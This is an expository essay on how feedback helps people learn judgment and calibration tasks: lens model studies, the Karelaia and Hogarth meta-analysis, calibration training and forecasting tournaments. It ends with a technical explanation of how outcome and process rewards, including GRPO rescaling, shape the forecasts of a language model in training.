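Someone who is told that Broker 2 is the best forecaster doesn't have to discover it. Comparing this person with someone who sees only outcomes may therefore test whether people can follow instructions rather than which kind of feedback helps them learn. Björkman made a related point in 1972. He argued that researchers should separate feedback from "feedforward", his term for task information given in instructions, and what people know about a task from the policy they adopt for it.

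Most of what researchers call cognitive feedback seems to work as instruction. Steinmann's 24 students did equally well whether they received only statistics about the task or also information about their own performance. In experiments by Balzer and colleagues, the parts of the feedback that added nothing were those describing the learner's own judgments.

The comparison still isn't trivial, partly because people who know a good rule often don't follow it. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave students a simple rule that would have made them right 70% of the time. Students who could earn money for accuracy did worse than those who couldn't, because they kept changing strategy after mistakes. Telling students that 70% was about as well as anyone could do worked no better than encouraging them to beat the rule, but warning them that abandoning it would probably hurt their performance did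 help. In a second experiment, people who had expertise, or thought they had, used the rule less and did worse as a result.

The comparison with least squares showed that the relation between cues and outcomes could also be worked out from the outcomes. People who learned from outcomes lacked only a method for doing so. The experiments therefore show how much worse people judge when they must infer the relation than when they are told it.

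Hoffman, Earle and Slovic (1981) found a way to make the relation between cues and outcomes clear without stating it. They had 182 people learn to predict a number from three cues, some of which had curved relations to it. People didn't learn the curved task from separate outcomes, even when they could choose which combinations of cues to see. They learned it when the computer let them adjust the cues continuously and played a tone whose pitch followed the number. By moving one cue at a time, they could trace the curve from the rise and fall in pitch. Because nobody had given them the weights, this is a better example of learning than most of the experiments with task information. A display that showed the properties of the task along with those of the person's own responses was also effective.

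### Transfer, and what happens when the information stops

If information about a task only teaches people how to do that task, its benefits should end there. Steinmann tested this in 1974 by giving 16 students a series of eight tasks. Four students received outcomes, four received statistics about the task, and eight received statistics about both the task and their own performance. Both groups that received statistics improved more in knowledge and consistency than the group that received outcomes. The eight students who received both kinds of statistics also made better use of outcomes afterwards. Earlier tasks improved their consistency on later ones, but not their knowledge. This fits the idea that people can learn a general habit of sticking to a rule, but the evidence comes from eight people.

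Knowing how one cue relates to the outcome can hinder learning about another. Lindberg and Brehmer (1980) taught two-cue tasks to 36 students who already knew how one of the cues related to the outcome. This knowledge helped them learn about the second cue if its relation had the same shape, but hindered them if the shape was different. Describing only part of a task may therefore mislead people about the rest.

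People who fully understand a task don't seem to need continuing feedback. Howson's fully instructed participants became more accurate when their feedback stopped, though they believed the opposite. This is encouraging for anyone who can give the information only once, but the result covers only the next block of laboratory trials, so it doesn't show whether the accuracy would last a year in a clinic. The doctors in Wigton's 1990 study kept improving over six months, but they were still having feedback sessions.

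In most of these experiments, the researchers could provide task information because they had built the task and knew the weights. Elsewhere, the natural source is an expert, but experts may not describe their own judgment well. Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher (1970) had 96 students learn to predict another person's judgments about the growth of developing countries. Students who saw a description of that person's policy from a regression analysis learned to predict the judgments with substantial accuracy, while those who saw the person's own account, in words or numbers, did significantly less well.

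The alternative is to collect many past cases, estimate the cue weights by regression and give them to people as task information. This works only if someone has recorded the outcomes and the relations between cues and outcomes have not changed since. If they have changed, people using the old weights will have to learn this from new outcomes and, like the nurses in Peterson's experiment, may adjust slowly.

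## What the pooled evidence shows, and the results that disagree

Many of the experiments on task information had fewer than ten people per group, and their tasks differed. Combining their results statistically is one way to check whether the advantage of task information holds up, and Karelaia and Hogarth did this in their analysis of lens model research.

Karelaia and Hogarth found about 200 works that might contain the right data and kept the 78 with full or nearly full lens model statistics. They left out studies that had no criterion, used averaged judgments, or asked people to predict another person's judgments. The remaining works date from 1954 to 2006 and contain almost 320,000 judgments. They divided these works into 259 environments, each consisting of one task under one set of conditions. The environments had an average of 19 people each.

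In 186 of these environments, people could learn over several blocks of trials, usually about 100 trials in all. Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first block with the last. One of their measures, matching times consistency (G × R_s), leaves out the predictability of the task. It rose on average from 0.51 to 0.71.

They also recorded whether people received feedback in the form of outcomes, cognitive information, task information, something else, or nothing. These categories overlap, since their counts add up to 150 but only 131 environments had the necessary data. Some of the people counted under task information must therefore have also seen outcomes or their own weights.

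### Why the raw gains mislead

| Feedback | Environments | G × R_s in the first block | Gain by the last block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcomes | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive information | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

People who were given task information gained twice as much as people who were shown outcomes, but they started much lower. Adding each group's gain to its starting level gives a final level of about 0.70 for both. People with no feedback finished highest, at about 0.77.

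That last figure is a sign of how different the groups were. People can't learn unknown weights without feedback, so those in the ten environments must either have known something about the task already, perhaps from the instructions or the cue names, or have become more consistent with practice. With only ten environments, a few unusual studies could also have produced the result.

Performance in the first block also overstates the starting level of people who see an outcome after every trial, because they begin learning at once. In Peterson's experiment, they had ranked the cues correctly after 40 trials. Measuring from the first block therefore makes their gain look smaller than it is.

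Karelaia and Hogarth used regression to make the comparison fairer, controlling for the starting level, the number of trials, the number of cues and how strongly the cues were correlated. They also controlled for how unequal the best weights were, whether people had to work out the cue values, how expert they were, and whether the study took place in a laboratory.

Groups that started lower gained more, by 0.03 to 0.06 for every 0.10 of difference, depending on the regression. People given task information started 0.18 below people given outcomes, which by itself would give them an extra gain of 0.05 to 0.10. They actually gained 0.18 more, so the difference in starting level leaves roughly 0.08 to 0.13 unexplained. The full regressions estimated the benefit of task information at 0.08 to 0.12 and gave no evidence that outcomes or cognitive information helped.

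The benefit is modest, and its size is uncertain. The regressions had about a dozen predictors and only 91 environments. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest estimate runs from just above zero to 0.16, and the interval for the highest runs from 0.03 to 0.21.

Karelaia and Hogarth reported no significant effect of task information on achievement, but this may still be consistent with the result for G × R_s. The learning tasks had an average predictability of 0.82, so an improvement of 0.08 to 0.12 in G × R_s should raise achievement by only 0.07 to 0.10, and an analysis of 98 environments could easily miss so small an effect. Still, the pooled evidence that task information improves people's use of the cues is stronger than the evidence that it makes their judgments more accurate.

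All these figures come from the February 2007 working paper. Karelaia and Hogarth published a revised version in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2008. It covers 249 environments instead of 259, so its exact figures may differ. They summarised the revised analysis, which drew on 86 papers and 5,079 people, in the 2007 newsletter of the Brunswik Society. Task information still improved learning and cognitive information still didn't. They were more negative about outcomes than before, concluding that outcomes alone made people less consistent and didn't affect matching or achievement.

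### Castellan's experiment with arrows

The pooled data do not include Castellan's experiment with 972 students, in which he found no benefit from information about the cues. That experiment had three times as many participants as the larger of the two baseball experiments by Balzer and his colleagues.

Besides the correct arrow after each trial, most of the students saw a five-second message after every 10 or 20 trials. It gave the weights of the two cues, the weights the student had been using, both sets of weights, or the percentage of correct predictions. Some students saw messages covering only recent trials, some saw messages covering all trials so far, and some saw both.

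The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last 100 of the 300 trials, averaged over these three arrangements.

| Feedback | One useful cue | Two useful cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes only | 73.6 | 71.1 |
| Outcomes and the cues' weights | 74.4 | 69.0 |
| Outcomes and the student's own weights | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| Outcomes and both sets of weights | 72.2 | 68.6 |
| Outcomes and percentage correct | 74.4 | 70.6 |
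| Best possible strategy | 82 | 80 |

The kind of message made no systematic difference to accuracy. Castellan nevertheless concluded that every message except the percentage correct had made performance worse. He based this on how often students chose each arrow for each combination of cues, which differed by message in the first 200 trials but not in the last 100. Even that difference was inconsistent, because the students who saw their percentage correct were the furthest from the best strategy when only one cue was useful and the closest when both were. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these messages didn't help and much weaker evidence that they did harm.

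The messages were also weak as task information, partly because they gave each cue's weight but not its direction. Castellan told students that the weights ran from 0, for a useless cue, to 1, for a cue that would always give the right answer. A student who read that the bars had a weight of 0.6 would know that the bars mattered, but not whether vertical bars went with the left arrow or the right one.

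The second weakness was noise. Over 20 trials, a useless cue will typically appear to have a weight of about 0.2 by chance, so messages about recent trials could make it look slightly useful. Castellan suspected that this variability was the main reason students did poorly with such messages.

### Direction as the missing information

Extra feedback usually helps people when the cues are numbers but not when each cue has only two values. Newell, Weston, Tunney and Shanks tried to explain this difference in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009). Their experiments suggested that it comes from the direction in which each cue predicts the outcome.

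This fits what people do in other tasks. Someone who learns that a numerical cue has a large weight will probably assume that high values go with high outcomes. In most experiments that is correct, so knowing the weight is useful. People have no such expectation about squares and left arrows, so knowing the same weight is nearly useless for those cues.

Direction probably isn't the whole explanation for Castellan's results, because his students could also learn it from the outcomes, and most seem to have done so. When only one cue was useful, students who saw only outcomes chose the likelier arrow on about 88% of the last 100 trials. Always choosing it would have made them right 82% of the time. Choosing it 88% of the time gives

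0.88 × 0.82 + 0.12 × 0.18 ≈ 0.74

which is almost exactly how accurate they were. A message that included direction could have helped them early on. By the end, they would have gained more from advice to choose the likelier arrow every time.

### Harmful feedback outside judgment research

Feedback can also lower performance on many other kinds of task. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 comparisons between people who received information about their performance and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but it lowered performance in more than a third of the comparisons. Neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this.

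Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), suggest that feedback is more likely to do harm when it shifts people's attention from the task to themselves. Feedback that contained praise or destructive criticism had weaker effects than feedback without such personal content. Feedback also helped less on complex or unfamiliar tasks, where people presumably need it most.

Their explanation concerns motivation, and they deliberately leave learning aside. Most of the feedback they studied was more like a grade than a description of the cues. Their results are a good reason not to assume that feedback helps, but they can't be used to estimate how often task information fails.

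### Limits of the pooled data

In most real judgments, the cues are correlated. For example, a patient with one risk factor for heart disease often has others. Yet the cues were uncorrelated in 62% of Karelaia and Hogarth's laboratory environments, compared with none of the field environments. Only 8% of the laboratory learning studies had highly correlated cues.

It isn't clear how correlation between cues affects the value of task information. Exact weights matter less when cues are correlated, so task information should help less. Consistent with this, the authors' summary for the Brunswik Society reports that people responded more to feedback when the cues were only weakly correlated. But a preliminary check in the working paper had suggested that task information was more likely to help when the cues were correlated.

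The training was also short, averaging 103 trials, which is too few to show whether people who see only outcomes would catch up after several thousand. In one of the three regressions on achievement, every 100 additional trials was associated with an increase of about 0.06, but the number of trials had no significant effect in the other two.

Few papers reported results for individuals, so Karelaia and Hogarth had to represent each environment by its average, which can hide differences between people. An average gain of 0.10 could mean that everyone improved by 0.10, or that half the group improved by 0.30 while the other half got worse by 0.10. Many environments also came from the same paper as others, and so shared researchers and similar materials, but Karelaia and Hogarth treated them as separate observations. They knew that their environments weren't a random sample and used significance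 tests only as a rough guide.

Measurement error may account for some of the differences between studies. Random error lowers correlations. If the true correlation between judgments and criterion is 0.60 and the judgments have a reliability of 0.80, the observed correlation will be about 0.60 × √0.80 ≈ 0.54. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, found that correcting for such problems raised the lens model values and made the studies more alike. These corrections need care in research on feedback, because a person's inconsistency lowers reliability, and feedback can change that inconsistency.

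A more basic criticism is that the regressions behind the lens model equation give each person a single set of weights for a whole block of trials. Someone who switches between two overlapping cues from case to case may judge well and still look inconsistent. Brunswik stressed that people can substitute one cue for another, and *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* criticises later researchers for concentrating on achievement instead of this process.

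## Feedback on the accuracy of stated probabilities

Achievement, the main measure in lens model research, is the correlation between a person's judgments and the true values, so it doesn't show whether the judgments are too high overall or too extreme. It takes many outcomes, rather than one, to show that someone's 70% forecasts are wrong, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

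Suppose someone keeps giving a 70% chance to unrelated events whose true chance is 50%. After ten forecasts, about five of the events will have happened. If the true chance were 70%, five or fewer would still happen 15% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the forecasts are too high. After 100 forecasts, about 50 of the events will have happened, which is more than four standard deviations below the 70 expected if the forecasts were accurate.

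### Why honesty gives the best score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Researchers average it over many forecasts, and lower is better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if q equals p. For an event with a probability of 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.9 and 0.30 for stating 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters can get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe, and this property also makes such rules attractive as rewards for AI models.

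Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1, so forecasters would do best to exaggerate.

Some researchers also add the squared error on the event *not* happening, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no question, so scores run from 0 to 2. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) uses this version and gives a score of 0.125 for a 75% forecast of something that happens. The single-error version used here gives 0.0625.

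Stating honest probabilities reliably gives a better score only over many forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who states 90% will score better than one who states 70% seven times in ten. The honest forecaster still does better by an average of 0.04 per forecast, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.18, so it takes about 84 forecasts for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error.

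### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can get a poor Brier score through poor calibration or poor discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Discrimination, also called resolution, is the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, repeat the example of a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. The doctor is almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help parents know whether to expect a boy or a girl.

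To separate the two, researchers group the forecasts by stated probability. Group k has n_k forecasts of f_k, and a share o_k of its events happen. With N forecasts and an overall share of o, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the decomposition as

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

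The first term is calibration error. The second is discrimination, which lowers the score. The third is the variability of the events, which forecasters cannot control.

In a hypothetical example, two forecasters judge the same 100 events, half of which happen. One says 50% every time. The other says 90% for 50 of the events, of which 35 happen, and 10% for the other 50, of which 15 happen.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Variability | Brier score |
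| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same, with 90% changed to 70% and 10% to 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The first two forecasters have the same score but need different help. The overconfident one can reach 0.21 by stating less extreme numbers, without learning anything about the events. The one who always says 50% has to learn which events are more likely.

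### Training people to be calibrated

Most people are overconfident. According to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, people typically get only 75% of questions right when they say they are 90% sure.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tried to correct this with intensive practice. In the first of two experiments, people completed 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, choosing between two answers and stating how likely their choice was to be right. After each session, the researchers spent five to ten minutes reviewing a graph of the person's calibration with them, along with measures such as the Brier score and overconfidence. Calibration clearly improved, and nearly all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The benefit carried over modestly to several related tasks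 and not at all to two others. Stone and Opel add that discrimination didn't improve.

The researchers never told participants the correct answer to any question, so the improvement in their calibration did not come from learning about Panama or the Magna Carta. This fits the decomposition, which suggests that people can become better calibrated without learning more about the subject.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of their 24 trainees between three months and a year later. Twelve untrained people were overconfident by 5.7 percentage points on average, while the trainees were underconfident by 2.9. The untrained group claimed certainty on 22% of the questions and was right on 85% of those, compared with 10% and 96% for the trainees. Eight researchers and assistants who knew the literature on overconfidence were underconfident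 by 6.8 points, apparently because they had overcorrected.

However, the training hadn't taught people to recognise hard questions. Like everyone else, the trainees were less confident on hard questions than on easy ones, but the gap in their confidence was only 30% as large as the gap in their accuracy, compared with 37% for untrained people and 60% for the experts. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warned that the trainees might have looked well calibrated only because the new test was about as hard as the ones they had trained on. *Categorical Confidence* similarly suggests that feedback may teach people to adjust the probabilities they state without improving their sense of what they know.

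In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) had people forecast football games in four sessions of 55 forecasts each, with feedback before each of the last three. Those who saw how well calibrated they were became better calibrated, in a single step between the second and third sessions. Telling people only the outcomes had very little effect. Feedback about discrimination did hardly any better, probably because people can't learn from a low discrimination score which team will win.

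### Performance feedback or knowledge of the subject

In one experiment, Stone and Opel compared feedback on performance with information about the subject. Eighty-four students who knew little about art viewed 100 slides of artworks and stated the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. Then 29 students discussed their own calibration graphs with an experimenter for a few minutes, 30 heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period, and 25 did an unrelated task. All the students then judged 100 new slides. Half the slides in each set were hard and half were easy.

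| Training | Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | Discrimination, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | Discrimination, easy slides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration graph | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Art lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

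The graph reduced only overconfidence, while the lecture improved only discrimination. Both benefits were significantly larger than the change in the untrained group only on the hard slides. On the easy slides, the untrained students improved too. The students who saw their graph became less overconfident mainly by avoiding estimates of 0% and 100%.

The lecture also made students more overconfident on the easy slides. Stone and Opel think the students knew they had learned something but couldn't tell how much, and assumed it was a lot. This overconfidence worsened their scores. After the lecture, students chose the right period for 71% of the hard slides, up from 57%, but their average Brier score on those slides was 0.23. By the decomposition, someone who knew only the overall share of later works and stated it for every slide would have scored about 0.24, which is only slightly worse.

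Information about a subject doesn't always increase overconfidence. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people study samples of European and American handwriting. The participants then identified 71% of new samples correctly, compared with 51% for people without training, and were also better calibrated. But they had to work out any rules for themselves, whereas the art students received lists of features that may have seemed more reliable than they were.

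Outcomes have less predictable effects on confidence. In a 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, people answered five questions that looked easy but weren't. Those who then learned the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others stayed overconfident. But Stankov and Crawford (1997) found that outcomes increased overconfidence on a vocabulary test. Stone and Opel suggest that outcomes improve calibration when they happen to show people accurately how well they are doing. This might also explain why even simple outcomes improved calibration when Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) had people forecast stock prices.

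### Weather forecasters and forecasting tournaments

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration outside the laboratory. They repeatedly make similar forecasts and soon see what happened, and Stone and Opel note that meteorology, unlike most of medicine, trains people in calibration. Because forecasters get repetition, prompt feedback and training together, we can't tell from their example which matters most.

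The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence about training. It was one of five research groups in a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Its volunteers forecast political events, such as whether Italy's prime minister would leave office by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probabilistic reasoning. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where possible and watch for overconfidence.

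Mellers and colleagues found that the course, which took about 45 minutes, improved both calibration and discrimination. Among people working alone in the first year, it lowered the average Brier score for forecasts made in a question's first week from 0.22 to 0.20, and in the second year from 0.23 to 0.21. (The paper gives double these figures because it uses the scale from 0 to 2.)

On some questions the course seemed to do harm. One was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such events had happened in the past, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams did worse on this question, with an average score of 0.72, than untrained individuals, who averaged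 0.66. The trained teams' low estimates may well have been the better judgment, and it took many questions to show that training helped.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts from three years of the competition. Among people working alone, training reduced overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points. Confidence fell from 64.9% to 63.5%, and accuracy rose from 60.7% to 61.5%. Among people working in teams, training reduced overconfidence from 2.8 to 0.7 points. The benefit lasted throughout the forecasting year.

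These are effects of instruction. All the forecasters received Brier scores, so the tournament had no comparison group for measuring the effect of the scores. The instruction itself included some feedback, because the course had a test in which people stated their confidence in their answers and then found out how accurate they had been.

Mellers and colleagues attributed some of the forecasters' good calibration to clear feedback over a long period. The later analysis by Moore and colleagues gives this little support, because people in their second or third year were no better calibrated than people in their first. They say calibration was good from the outset, but contradict themselves on whether it improved within a year. The scores may still have helped forecasters retain what the course taught, as the researchers suspect.

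The scores might have taught people little, partly because they came late. Questions stayed open for more than three months on average. A Brier score also combines calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the question, so someone who sees a score of 0.20 can't tell whether to state less extreme probabilities or learn more about the subject. For the same reason, the scores can't show that these volunteers were as well calibrated as weather forecasters. Moore and colleagues compare the volunteers' average score of 0.14 in the last week of a question with 0.13 for forecasts of next-day rain, but the two groups were predicting very different things.

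### Matching the feedback to the error

The best way to improve calibration is to show people how often they were right at each level of confidence. One or two rounds are often enough, though the correction may not hold on questions that are much easier or harder. To improve discrimination, people need information that separates likely events from unlikely ones. They can get it by being taught about the subject, as in the art lecture, or by being taught how to find it, as in the advice to look up how often similar events had happened. The tournament course combined such advice with warnings about overconfidence, which would explain why it improved both calibration and discrimination.

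This division also changes how to read the earlier experiments on cues. Balzer and his colleagues found that telling people how accurate they were gave no benefit beyond that of task information, but they measured point predictions and never asked how sure people were. Stone and Opel expect that feedback on accuracy would have shown a benefit if the experiments had asked this.

A calibration graph is made entirely of outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argued that people who know every earlier outcome when they make each forecast should always expect to be well calibrated, and that calibration training may therefore be misplaced. This holds for someone who uses those outcomes perfectly, but Benson and Önkal's participants learned very little from seeing outcomes and much more when someone had sorted and counted them.

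## How outcome and process rewards change an AI model

When a language model trains on forecasts, an algorithm uses each outcome to score the model's forecasts, then uses the scores to change the model slightly. Whether this improves the model's forecasts depends on how the algorithm compares the scores, because the worse of two forecasts often scores better on a single outcome.

### Sampling and scoring several answers

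A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce many different answers. One step of reinforcement learning goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
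2. A person or program scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It changes the parameters slightly, so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used this procedure to train a model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about news events, in batches of 32. The outcomes were already known, but the model saw only news from before the forecast date. For each question, it wrote four separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. The reward was the log score, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened.

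### The policy gradient

The last step needs a rule for changing the parameters. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model answers question x with y, and R(y) for the score of that answer. The model's average score on the question is

J = Σ π(y | x) · R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so

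∇J = Σ ∇π(y | x) · R(y) = Σ π(y | x) · R(y) · ∇log π(y | x)

The second step uses the fact that ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π. This turns the last sum into an average over answers the model itself writes, so a few sampled answers are enough to estimate it. This average is the policy gradient. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ∇log π(y | x) is the direction that makes answer y more likely, and the score determines how far to move and whether to move forwards or backwards.

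Raw scores make a poor multiplier. Negative Brier scores are never above zero, for example, so every forecast the model tried would become less likely, the good ones included. This would still work on average, since worse forecasts would lose more, but it would be very noisy. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to zero. With G answers and scores r_1 to r_G, the algorithm uses

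A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

and moves the parameters in the direction of the average of A_i · ∇log π(y_i | x). A_i is the group-relative advantage of answer i. The group's average includes the answer's own score, which shrinks the average update by a factor of (G − 1)/G but leaves its direction unchanged. Most algorithms also limit how far the model can move in one step.

With an outcome reward, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before stating a probability, a good score makes all 500 more likely, whether or not they helped.

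### An event with a 70% chance

In a variant of the earlier example, a model samples forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 for an event with a 70% chance, and the reward is the negative Brier score.

| | Event occurs (70%) | Event doesn't occur (30%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Score of 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Lead of 0.7 over 0.9 | −0.08 | +0.32 | +0.04 |
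| Advantage of 0.7 | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| Advantage of 0.7 after rescaling | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |

The update favors the worse forecast, 0.9, 70% of the time. Training can still work because the updates that favor 0.7 are four times as large and outweigh the others on average. As before, it takes about 84 such events for the average lead of 0.7 over 0.9 to reach twice its standard error. A batch of 32 would still favor 0.9 about 11% of the time. With the log score, 65 events would be enough.

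Sampling more forecasts for the same event doesn't reduce this kind of noise. All the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome, so if a forecast of 0.9 scores better than one of 0.7 once, it does so in every comparison. Finding out which forecast is better requires more events.

### Rescaling the scores

The last row of the table shows the effect of also dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In a group of two, the standard deviation is half the gap between the scores, so the advantages are always +1 and −1, and losing by a large margin counts no more than losing by a small one. The forecast of 0.7 loses seven times in ten, so its average advantage is −0.4. Training therefore favors overconfidence, and using more events makes this error more certain.

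Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, worked out what rescaled training aims for. In large groups, it pushes the model's forecasts as if the outcomes had different probabilities. To find these, divide each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, then scale the results to add up to 1. If half the group says 0.7 and half says 0.9, the standard deviations are 0.04 when the event occurs and 0.16 when it doesn't, so the new target is

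(0.7 / 0.04) / (0.7 / 0.04 + 0.3 / 0.16) ≈ 0.90

The model trains as if the event had a 90% chance.

The distortion also feeds on itself. If a model's forecasts cluster tightly around some value m, the standard deviation of their Brier scores is proportional to 1 − m when the event occurs and to m when it doesn't. For a true probability p, the target t then satisfies

t / (1 − t) = p / (1 − p) × m / (1 − m)

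When p = 0.7, the target is correct, at 0.70, for a model whose forecasts center on 0.5. But the target moves to 0.84 once the forecasts center on 0.70, and to 0.93 once they center on 0.84. The log score gives the same equation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, saw this in simulations, where the forecasts moved to the most extreme values available. The effect is less predictable with more than two possible outcomes, because rescaling can then also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another, as Ye and colleagues note.

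Rescaling makes more sense in mathematics, where luck doesn't decide whether an answer is right. *DeepSeekMath* describes sampling 64 answers to each question. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a single correct answer among the 64 has an advantage of 0.98 without rescaling and 7.9 with it, so the model learns more from a rare success on a hard problem. In forecasting, honest probabilities are the best policy because confident mistakes carry large penalties, and rescaling removes those penalties. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives this as a reason for not rescaling, and Turtel and colleagues don't rescale either.

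### Building a process reward model

A process reward needs something that can score individual steps. People can do it, but a model in training writes far too many answers for them to read. Developers therefore collect labels for a limited set of answers and train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict them. The usual procedure has three stages:

1. A model writes solutions to many problems, and the developers split each one into steps, often at the line breaks.
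2. Someone labels each step 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Some datasets also have a neutral label.
3. The process reward model reads the problem and the steps so far and estimates the probability r_t that step t is correct. Training adjusts it to minimize −Σ [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)], where y_t is the label.

This last formula is the log score with its sign reversed, so the process reward model does best if r_t equals the true probability that a labeler would approve the step.

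*FreePRM* (2025) describes human labels as high-quality but expensive. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains a cheaper method called Math-Shepherd. A model completes the solution several times from the step being labeled, and the label is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the label is 0.75. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a more lenient version, in which the label is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. With eight attempts, a step from which only one attempt in ten succeeds on average would still get a 1 more than half the time.

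These automatic labels measure how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a given step, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a good label if the model tends to correct itself later, and a right step gets a bad one if the model is too weak to finish the problem. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use "process reward model" both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the chance of eventually getting the right answer.

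The difference is especially important in forecasting. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a sound reasoning step leads to a forecast of 0.7 while a poor one leads to a forecast of 0.9. If each step's label comes from scoring its forecast against what happened, the poor step gets the better label 70% of the time. These labels apply to individual steps, as a process reward does, but they depend on luck as much as an outcome reward. Removing the luck requires a judge who evaluates the reasoning itself.

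A program can sometimes score a model's steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) used school mathematics problems that came with worked solutions, and set the process reward to the share of the model's steps that matched the worked solution. It also tested combining this with an outcome reward, with the process reward weighted at 90%, 50% or 10%. Forecasting questions rarely come with worked solutions that a program could use this way.

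### Where the step scores enter

Step scores affect the policy gradient through the advantages. The method in *DeepSeekMath* rescales each step score by subtracting the average of all the step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the rescaled scores for its own step and every later one.

Suppose two answers have three steps each. All of answer A's steps are correct, but only the first of answer B's steps is.

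| Step | Score in A | Advantage in A | Score in B | Advantage in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | +2.12 | 1 | −2.12 |
| 2 | 1 | +1.41 | 0 | −2.83 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.71 | 0 | −1.41 |

With an outcome reward and the same rescaling, every token in A would have an advantage of +1 and every token in B an advantage of −1. The step scores penalize B most where it went wrong. B's correct first step also gets a negative advantage because of the steps that followed it. If both answers began with the same words, the two advantages for that step would cancel out, and the model would learn only from the point where the answers diverged.

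Outcome and process rewards are closely related mathematically. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines process reward models broadly enough to include outcome rewards, which treat the whole answer as one step.

### Comparing rewards with human feedback

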